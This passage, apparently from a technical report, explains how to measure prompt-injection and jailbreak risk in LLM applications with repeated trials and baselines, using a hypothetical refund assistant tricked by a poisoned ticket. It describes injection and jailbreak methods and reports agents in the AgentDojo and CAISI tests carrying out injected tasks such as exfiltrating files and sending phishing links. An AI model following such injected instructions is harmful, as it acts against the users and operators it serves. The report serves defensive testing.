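# Repeated trials, baselines and control cases in security tests of LLM applications

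## How an LLM application is tested for security

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large amount of writing. An LLM application is a product built around one, such as a customer-service chatbot, a tool that screens job applications, or an assistant that reads email and acts on it. In a security test, the application's operator, or someone they hire, tries to make the application misbehave as an attacker would want, to find out whether this is possible and how easy it is.

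The same attack on an LLM application can fail on one run and work on the next, whereas ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time. The odds of success can also shift whenever the operator or the model's supplier changes something. Testers therefore borrow methods from experimental science. They repeat each case many times. They also measure a baseline, which is the application's behaviour before a change, to compare with its later behaviour. To find out what the attack itself contributed, they run control cases, which differ from the attack in one known respect.

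### The path of a request

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A shop gives its support staff an assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads customer tickets, looks up the shop's help articles, and can issue refunds. The shop's one firm rule is that an approval check must come before any refund. An attacker posing as an ordinary customer sends a ticket containing text that tells the assistant to skip the check. The harmful outcome is a refund issued without the check. A rude reply might embarrass the shop, but it is not the attacker's goal.

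IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, names the usual parts of such an application: an input filter, a system prompt, an external knowledge base, the model and an output filter. With the tools through which the assistant acts, a request takes roughly this path:

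1. A support worker asks the assistant to deal with a ticket. The input filter screens the incoming text and may block it or cut parts out.
2. Retrieval, the step that searches a document store, finds the help articles that best match the ticket.
3. The application joins everything into one long text: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, including the rule about approval), the worker's request, the ticket and the articles.
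4. The model continues that text. Its output may be a reply for the worker. It may also be a tool call, a short structured passage that ordinary program code reads as a request to run the approval check or to issue a refund.
5. Permission rules decide whether a tool call may go ahead. If it may, the code runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.
6. The output filter screens the finished reply before the worker sees it.

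The filters and the permission rules together make up the policy layer, which sits outside the model. If the refund assistant's approval rule exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, an attacker can get a refund by persuading the model to make the refund call. A sound permission rule prevents this by rejecting any refund call with no approval on file. A test result therefore applies to one configuration, which is a fixed combination of model version, system prompt, document index, policy layer and sampling settings.

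### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. The shop's rule and the attacker's ticket, for example, arrive as a single text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker supplies text, called the payload, which the application takes in as data and the model then follows as an instruction. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a simple example in which an employer asks an LLM to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the candidate's CV contains a line instructing the model to call that candidate the best fit.

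In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the payload. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the payload in something the application will read, such as a web page, a document or a message, and another person's ordinary request triggers it. According to NIST, a direct attacker only needs to be able to query the application, while an indirect attacker needs control over a resource the application takes in. The poisoned ticket is an indirect attack because the support worker is the user and the ticket is material for the assistant to process. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* lists tickets among the carriers. If the shop let customers chat with the assistant themselves, a customer who typed the same words would be making a direct attack. The difference matters because, as IMDA points out, a filter on the user's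 prompt may not cover a payload that arrives in retrieved material.

Jon Cefalu reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, according to NCC Group's *Exploring prompt injection attacks*, and Riley Goodside made it public that September. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated the indirect form against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and code-completion engines, and showed that planted text could control whether and how an application called other services. The refund attack depends on this control because the attacker has no access to the payment system, but the assistant does.

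Jailbreaking is a related term that sources define differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of application risks, treats it as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. IMDA uses the word roughly as a synonym for direct injection. NIST defines it as an attack by the user that gets round restrictions on the model's output. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. His own definitions, reposted in Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two by their target. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application through untrusted text joined to the developer's trusted text. An attack that doesn't involve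 joining the two is not prompt injection under his definition.

Willison's distinction is more useful to a tester because it affects what to count. The shop installed the refund assistant to issue refunds, so issuing one is not forbidden in itself. A tester who searched the replies for forbidden content, as one would after a jailbreak attempt, could record no failures even if the shop was losing money on refunds the assistant shouldn't have issued.

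### How a model picks its words

The variation from run to run starts with how a model produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities, randomly draws one token according to them, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats.

Temperature is a setting that stretches or flattens the probabilities. For a token with score z, the probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of that same quantity over all tokens, where T is the temperature. Suppose the refund assistant has just read the poisoned ticket and only two tokens are in play. CHECK begins a call to the approval check and has a score of 2. REFUND begins a call that issues the money and has a score of 0. The probability of REFUND is then 1/(1 + exp(2/T)):

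| Temperature | Probability of CHECK | Probability of REFUND |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

At temperature 1, the attack works about one time in eight, even though the payload and the application stay the same between runs. In a real reply, the model makes many such random draws, one for each token, and each token affects the scores of those that follow. Once REFUND is in the text, an amount and an account number are likely to come next.

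As the temperature approaches zero, so does the probability of REFUND, and software commonly treats a setting of zero as "take the top-scoring token". A temperature of zero protects the shop from this payload only because CHECK scores higher. A payload that raised REFUND's score above CHECK's would work every time at temperature zero but would sometimes fail at temperature 1.

Another common setting, top_p, trims the list before the draw. AWS's *Request and Response* explains that, for Anthropic's Claude models, the software ranks the tokens by probability and cuts the list off once their combined probability reaches a chosen level. With top_p at 0.85 and temperature at 1, CHECK alone reaches that level, so REFUND drops out.

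The random draws come from a generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Each can be treated as a number between 0 and 1, where anything below 0.88 gives CHECK and anything above it gives REFUND. A seed whose first number is 0.42 will then give CHECK on every rerun, and one whose first number is 0.95 will give REFUND. A tester who fixes the seed and runs the case a hundred times has therefore seen only one draw, and can't tell from it that 12 per cent of requests run on other seeds will give REFUND. Fixing the seed helps to reproduce a fault, but not to find out how common it is.

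A fixed seed may not give identical replies on hosted models. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a best effort, with a small chance that outputs differ even when the seed, the request settings and the "system fingerprint" all match. (The fingerprint is a code for the state of OpenAI's servers, which may change a few times a year.) Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, however, says some variation is "currently not uncommon" even when seeds and fingerprints match. Cohere, another model supplier, states that consecutive requests with the same seed produce the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

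Some newer models ignore the settings that control randomness in their output. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top_p and top_k. OpenRouter reports the same of Claude Sonnet 5, and adds that a request containing these settings still succeeds. A test script can therefore set the temperature to zero without getting an error, and the tester will record a setting that had no effect.

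### A database and a model under the same probe

Many security testers come to LLM applications from the web, where the classic injection attack is SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a command in SQL, the database's language. *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024), an April post for the security consultancy NCC Group, compares testing for SQL injection with testing for prompt injection. A database engine is deterministic. The tester sends a probe containing SQL, and if the application responds differently from how it should, the tester learns that the hole exists and something about the database behind it. The same probe gets the same response next time, so a single clean result is informative.

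Selvi then tested that reasoning on a model. His payload should have made a small demonstration application always answer "Secure". The application answered "Insecure", and a tester used to testing web applications would have recorded it as protected. When Selvi sent the same input several more times, the payload worked. He offers this as an illustration and reports no success rate, so it shows that the outcome can change between identical attempts, but not how often. He adds that players of LLM hacking games already know this effect, because a payload that worked for a friend can fail for them, and the friend may just have been luckier.

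Testers can also make the opposite mistake and record a success that never happened. For example, a reply may list secret instructions that the model made up. Selvi advises repeating each payload, or minor variations of it, many times and then verifying any apparent success. This takes longer when the model is less deterministic or the service permits fewer connections. He therefore suggests settling before the test how many connections the testers may use and how to configure the model for more deterministic replies. Access to the system prompt also helps, since a tester who has the real instructions can recognise invented ones.

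Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in how it can be repaired. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that parameterised queries fix SQL injection at its source by ensuring that the database engine never treats user input as a command. An LLM only predicts the next token and has no inherent boundary between data and instructions, even when a defence marks some text as "data". David C therefore expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If he is right, a test of the refund assistant's model can't confirm that the vulnerability is gone. It has to estimate the remaining risk, which is harder to do with a single probe.

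### One payload, one reply, one verdict

The common test still works like the SQL probe. A tester sends a payload and reads the reply, and a judge (a rule, another model or a person) marks the attack as a success or a failure. Testers do this for each payload on a list and report the attack success rate, which IMDA defines as the percentage of cases in which the attacker gets the desired result. The lists can be long. In one exercise that IMDA describes, the testing firm AIDX took 68 seed questions about subjects such as race and religion, used LLMs to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts for a set of customer-service chatbots, and applied ten attack techniques to those prompts.

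A long list of payloads usefully covers more attacks, but it does not replace repeated trials of each one. If testers run each payload only once, they will usually record one that works one time in eight as a failure. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

Suppose the refund assistant answers the poisoned ticket with a polite note that refunds need approval, and the tester writes "resisted". That verdict leaves a good many questions open:

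- How often would the same ticket succeed if the attacker sent it again?
- Would the same demand work in other words? David C notes that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack.
- Did the payload reach the model at all, or did the input filter cut it out?
- If it did reach the model, which part of the application prevented the refund? IMDA cautions that a correct output can mask a fault further inside, and a permission rule may be covering for a model that tried to issue the money.
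- Would the assistant still issue a refund that a customer is owed? An application that refuses nearly everything looks secure and is useless to the shop.
- Had the verdict been "succeeded", was the payload the cause? The assistant might skip the check on ordinary tickets too.
- Does the reply match what happened in the payment system?
- Would a different judge have given the same verdict?
- Will the result hold next month, after the supplier has updated the model or the shop has rewritten a help article?

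## What one trial can prove

A single trial of the poisoned ticket is like one toss of a weighted coin. The ticket and the configuration together determine the probability, p, that the assistant issues a refund without the approval check. In the two-token example at temperature 1, p was 0.12. The tester of a real application doesn't know p and can infer it only from whether the refund went out.

This reasoning holds only if the trials are independent. Trials that share a fixed seed repeat the same random draw, and attempts within one long conversation can influence each other. Testers therefore need to reset the application between trials and let the random seed vary.

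### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

Suppose the refund goes out and the payment system has no approval on file. The tester then knows that the attack's success rate, p, is greater than zero for this configuration. A thousand failed attempts afterwards would suggest that p is small, but it would still be greater than zero. The shop can start on a repair without knowing more about the rate.

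Suppose instead that the assistant asks for approval. An assistant that is immune to the ticket would do this, but one that falls for it half the time would also pass half of all single-trial tests. One failed attack proves only that the payload doesn't work every time.

Many testers want a success of the first kind and have no interest in measuring p. This is common in red teaming, where people or other models look for ways to make a system misbehave. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), red teams often work towards an "existence proof" by collecting examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. The paper, by a group at Microsoft, criticises how researchers compare attack success rates but largely exempts this kind of red teaming because the results aren't measurements.

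Reporting only the best result from many attempts can still prove that an attack works, but it tends to exaggerate how often. Suppose a red team writes 20 payloads, each of which works 10 per cent of the time, and tries each one ten times. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least one payload will succeed three times or more. If the team reports only its best payload, readers will probably conclude that the attack works at least 30 per cent of the time. The team has certainly found a vulnerability, but it has to run the winning payload again in new trials to learn how often it works.

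The success must also involve real harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, from a set of 160 that Chu and colleagues had published for testing jailbreaks. They compared the requests with OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying with one would clearly violate it, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model does not fail by answering a harmless request, however often it does so. The refund test avoids this problem because the shop can specify the event it wants to prevent, although a judge may still be wrong about whether that event happened.

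### How much a run of failures rules out

If the ticket succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The tester can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true p were higher than this, more than 95 per cent of such tests would produce at least one success. Statisticians call this value the 95 per cent upper confidence bound.

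| Trials, with no success | 95% upper bound on p | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At 95 per cent confidence, one failed attempt shows only that a ticket works no more than 95 per cent of the time. The tester needs 59 failed attempts in a row to lower that bound to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

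The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The equation then reduces to np = 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, says that regulators require it. The paper also says that the rule applies to subgroups, which matters when a test covers many attacks. If a tester divides 300 trials equally among ten types of attack and none succeeds, the bound on the overall rate is 1 per cent. But each type has had only 30 trials, so the bound for each type is nearly 10 per cent.

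A result of zero failures also depends on how the tester looked for them. In drug safety, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to check how thorough the detection methods were. If the shop's tester reads 300 polite replies and never opens the payment system, the 1 per cent bound applies only to rude or compromising replies, not to refunds.

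The bound is an upper limit on p and a poor estimate of it. An assistant that could never issue an unapproved refund would still get a bound of 9.5 per cent from 30 trials. A tester who wants the probability that p lies below the bound has to start with some belief about p, because "95 per cent confidence" is not that probability. Laplace's rule of succession assumes at the start that every value of p is equally likely. After n failures, it gives the chance of success on the next attempt as 1/(n + 2), which is one in three after a single failure. The answer depends heavily on the starting belief when n is small, so after one trial it mostly reflects the tester's own assumption.

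### A footnote about 10,000 prompts

The same method works at other confidence levels if the tester replaces 0.05 with the chance of a miss that they are willing to accept. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, prefers this general form to the rule of three because researchers may want a level other than 95 per cent. Solving for n gives the number of trials needed:

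n = ln(accepted chance of a miss) / ln(1 − p).

A footnote in IMDA's starter kit says that detecting a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence would take "roughly 10,000 prompts" per risk category. With both p and the accepted chance of a miss at 0.0001, the formula gives ln(0.0001)/ln(0.9999), or about 92,000 prompts.

If the failure rate is 0.01 per cent, as in the footnote, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A tester who followed the footnote would miss the fault more than a third of the time, while believing that the chance of a miss was one in 10,000. At 99.99 per cent confidence, 10,000 prompts can detect only failure rates of about 0.09 per cent or higher, nine times the rate in the footnote.

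The footnote cites AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which came from an exercise that paired 17 organisations with specialist testing firms. The figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of those firms. He doesn't show how he got it; he may have divided one by the failure rate. Ten thousand prompts produce one failure on average, but many runs of that size produce none, and many others produce two or three.

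Mohiuddin and IMDA both use the number to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number makes their argument stronger. The mistake would mislead a tester who took 10,000 as a target. Few would reach even that, since AI Verify Foundation reports that most testers in the exercise used a few hundred cases. If 300 cases produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, a hundred times the 0.01 per cent rate in the footnote.

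### Three rates from one set of trials

An attacker can also repeat a trial. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a ticket that works 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 18 per cent after ten attempts and 87 per cent after a hundred.

The formula assumes that the shop blocks no attempts and that conditions stay the same throughout. If the shop suspended any account after five suspicious tickets, an attacker with only one account would have less than a 10 per cent chance of getting a refund. If a test reports p, the shop can calculate how much such a limit would reduce that chance.

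A set of repeated trials can yield three different success rates. The single-trial rate is the share of all trials that succeed. The any-of-k rate is the share of cases in which at least one of k trials succeeds, and the all-of-k rate is the share in which every one does. Suppose the tester writes five versions of the poisoned ticket and runs each one ten times:

| Ticket | Successes in ten trials | Any of ten? | All of ten? |
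|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes | yes |
| B | 5 | yes | no |
| C | 1 | yes | no |
| D | 0 | no | no |
| E | 0 | no | no |
| **Rate** | **16 of 50 (32%)** | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **1 of 5 (20%)** |

The tester could truthfully report an attack success rate of 20, 32 or 60 per cent. The same trials also give the rates for any smaller k. If a ticket succeeded s times in m trials, the chance that k of those trials, picked at random, are all failures is C(m − s, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Ticket C has one success in ten, so a random five of its trials include that success half the time. Across the five tickets, the any-of-5 rate is about 50 per cent.

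The shop loses money on the first unapproved refund, so it needs the any-of-k rate, with k set to the number of tickets an attacker could realistically send. The all-of-k rate suits a developer who wants a payload that reproduces the fault on demand. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for an all-of-k rate in jailbreak research because the usual count treats a prompt that works once in ten attempts like one that works every time. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts. To measure how consistently the attack itself works, a tester has to run the application again for each verdict.

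Putting a published average into the formula for k attempts gives wrong results when the tickets differ, as these five do. Ticket A always works, and no attempt in the table got a refund from D or E. With the average of 32 per cent, the formula gives an any-of-10 rate of 98 per cent, while the trials show 60 per cent. It gives an all-of-10 rate of about one in 90,000, while the trials show one in five.

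*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by treating the success probability itself as an unknown that varies. It uses a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, here called a and b. Averaging over the curve gives the chance of s successes in k attempts:

C(k, s) × B(s + a, k − s + b) / B(a, b),

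where B is a standard function called the beta function. Setting s to zero gives the chance that every attempt fails. With a = 1 and b = 9, for instance, the average success probability is 10 per cent and the chance that k attempts all fail is 9/(9 + k). An attacker with a hundred attempts then succeeds 92 per cent of the time. If every payload had a success probability of exactly 10 per cent, the attacker would be almost certain to succeed, because there would be no stubborn cases.

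### Comparing 0.89 with 0.31

Researchers have treated different kinds of success rate as equivalent. Chouldechova and colleagues critique one such comparison, from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang's group tested their new jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, against an established one, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat, an early Meta model. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31, so Huang's group concluded that their method was more effective.

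Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. Huang's group drew eight responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang's group ran the search for 500 steps and then drew one response. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while GCG's 0.31 is the share for which a single response was harmful. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

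Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The numbers don't show which attack is better, and they don't claim that GCG is. They suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search and count a request as successful if any of them works.

They then repeated the experiment to find out how much the sampling settings had contributed, drawing 49 responses to each of Huang's 100 requests under every setting. For the 13B model, the single-trial rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, whereas the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. A higher temperature made many individual requests less likely to succeed but lifted others from practically zero to a small probability. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-trial average,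 but not over 49 attempts. A request that goes from 0 to 3 per cent succeeds at least once 78 per cent of the time, while one that falls from 60 to 50 per cent still almost always succeeds at least once.

If repetition alone can raise a score this much, an attack's high score may be due to repetition too. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 attempts per request. For their baseline, they sent each request only once without a jailbreak, and it scored 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88, and most of the others below 0.6.

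The two groups used different judges, so the scores of 0.83 and 0.88 can't be compared exactly, though the Microsoft group expects the judges to mostly agree. Llama 2 is also several generations old, and its scores don't show how easily an attack would succeed against a current model. The experiment is still useful because its arithmetic applies to any model that samples its replies. A tester who runs the poisoned ticket 50 times to see whether it triggers an unapproved refund should also run an ordinary ticket 50 times.

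Readers can't detect such mismatches from the names of the rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one of several attacks achieves, while others use it for the score of the single best attack across all goals. Definitions are often ambiguous, and the published code often omits the calculation. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers first write down the probability they want to estimate, including what counts as a success, which goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts allowed. Two success rates are worth comparing if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the test measures both accurately. It also helps to keep the result of every trial, because nobody can recover a single-trial rate from a published any-of-k rate.

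### Why repeats say little about other payloads

A shop that runs one attack ticket a thousand times learns a lot about that ticket but much less about the next one an attacker will write, because all thousand results depend on the same wording. The correlation between two trials of the same payload, written ρ (rho), measures this dependence. It is 0 if every payload has the same success probability, and 1 if each payload either always works or never does.

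Suppose a test consists of n trials in total, with m repeats of each payload. If a single outcome has variance v, the average over one payload's repeats has variance v(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, because each trial overlaps with the m − 1 others. Averaging over all n/m payloads brings this down to v(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. For n independent trials, the variance would be v/n. The test is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent trials, called the effective sample size:

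n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For the five tickets, ρ is the variance in success probability between tickets divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. If we treat the observed shares as the true probabilities, ρ is 0.150/0.218, or about 0.69. The 50 trials then have an effective sample size of 50/(1 + 9 × 0.69), or about 7.

The formula helps a tester decide how to use a fixed number of trials. The table below shows three ways to use 1,000 trials when ρ is 0.5, with the upper bounds that would follow if no trial succeeded. The last column is approximate because it applies the zero-success formula to the effective sample size.

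| Payloads × repeats | Effective sample size | Bound for each payload tested | Approximate bound for payloads of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 20 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 × 10 | 182 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 95% | 0.3% |

A tester who wants to know whether an attacker could reuse one ticket should repeat that ticket many times. A tester who wants the average success rate across a class of tickets would do better to write more tickets and repeat each one less often. Estimating the any-of-k rate requires both many tickets and repeated trials, because it depends on how the success probabilities vary between tickets, which a single trial of each ticket can't show.

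Reworded payloads can be correlated too. Suppose a tester has a model reword each of 50 tickets in ten ways and runs every version once. If versions of the same ticket had a correlation of 0.5, the 500 trials would have an effective sample size of about 91.

When every trial fails, the results don't vary, so the tester can't calculate ρ from them. The tester must either use a value from an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded, or assume the worst case of ρ = 1 and count each payload once. Even a large effective sample size only covers attacks similar to those on the list. After testing a thousand tickets that all impersonate a manager, the shop would still know almost nothing about a ticket that hides its instructions in an attached invoice.

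## Experiments that repeat and vary the attack

The simplest experiment with a payload is to send it again with everything else unchanged. On most hosted models, the replies differ even at a temperature of zero.

### Why replies differ at temperature zero

A computer stores a fractional number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model computes each token's score by adding many products, so a different order of addition can give a slightly different score.

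Researchers disagree about what changes the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the graphics chips that run the models, where many threads work in parallel and their timing can decide which numbers are added first. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation, because the same multiplication repeated a thousand times on one chip gives exactly the same result. The company attributes the change to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same account. The refund assistant can therefore get slightly different scores for the same ticket depending on how many other people are using the server.

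To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies matched. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

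Rounding can change a token only when two candidates almost tie. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same question, in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run and "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in the other. Such swaps seem to be rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sparse differences, concentrated at a small number of token positions, across thousands of completions collected from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. But one swap can change all the text that follows. When Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The accuracy stopped varying when they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

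In the two-token example, CHECK led REFUND by two points, a gap too large for rounding to close. A payload that brought the two scores almost level could work at busy hours and fail at quiet ones, even at temperature zero. Spreading trials over the day is therefore worthwhile, because a hundred trials sent one after another to an idle server may all run with the same batch size and so give no more information than one trial.

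### From different wording to a different verdict

Replies to the same request can differ in wording without changing the test's verdict, so testers care about how often the verdict changes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest commercial models are much bigger. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections and sent each one to every model at four temperatures with five random seeds, which made 20 settings and 70,080 replies. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

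| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 replies have more chances to disagree than five.

Some of the changes at temperature zero came from the judge. Larsen found that even when all five replies to a request were identical, the judge gave them mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests to Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 to Llama. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature zero therefore came from the judge rather than the model. The middle label, partial compliance, also accounts for many of the changes. Across the four models and all 20 settings, 24.9 per cent of requests changed label on average, but only 11.4 per cent did when Larsen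 counted partial compliance as refusal. Because the shop either issues a refund or doesn't, the lower figure is the better guide for it.

Larsen also estimates how many trials a test needs by checking how often a small sample agrees with the majority label. For Llama, a single reply matched the majority of five 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one trial at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That advice suits tests of a model's typical behaviour, but in a security test the majority label can hide a risk. A request that gets compliance two times in five is labelled "refuse", yet an attacker would still succeed within a few attempts. Larsen's other results support this, since the median number of attempts an attacker should expect to need was two in the 454 pairings of request and model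 that produced any compliance.

The study provides little evidence of how often an application like the refund assistant would fail. Larsen sent plain harmful requests, with no attack wrapped around them, to models with no system prompt. Results were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, and it is debatable whether complying with those counts as a failure. Larsen also leaves open whether larger models vary as much. The experiment does show that, on these models, a tester who collected one reply per request would record some verdicts that another seed would reverse.

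### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

An agent is an LLM application that carries out tasks through tool calls, so testers have to judge the outcome of a test by what those calls did. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test environment for this purpose. It simulates an office suite, a team messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state that the agent can read and change, such as the emails in an inbox or the balance of an account.

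Every case in AgentDojo pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo places the payload where an outsider could realistically have put it, such as the body of an email, and the agent comes across it while using its tools to carry out the user's request. When the agent has finished, ordinary program code compares the state before and after to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because a payload that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

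The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 cases. The test is less varied than that number makes it look, because the cases share 27 attacker goals and the paper's main attack wraps all of them in the same message. Results from these cases are correlated, like results from reworded copies of one ticket.

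AgentDojo reports three rates: the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present, the share that it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The first rate helps to interpret the third. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task on its own, as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

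A shop could build a small version of this with a copy of its payment system, a few test customers, and a check for any refund that has no approval on file. The environment also needs testing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), an extended version of AgentDojo, fixed bugs in the original tasks and dropped some low-quality ones.

### The CAISI experiments of January 2025

The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of NIST, used its extended version to examine how the method of testing affects the result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI added injection tasks with more serious consequences, and the agents frequently carried them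 out. These tasks included running a program from an untrusted address, sending out the user's files in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet.

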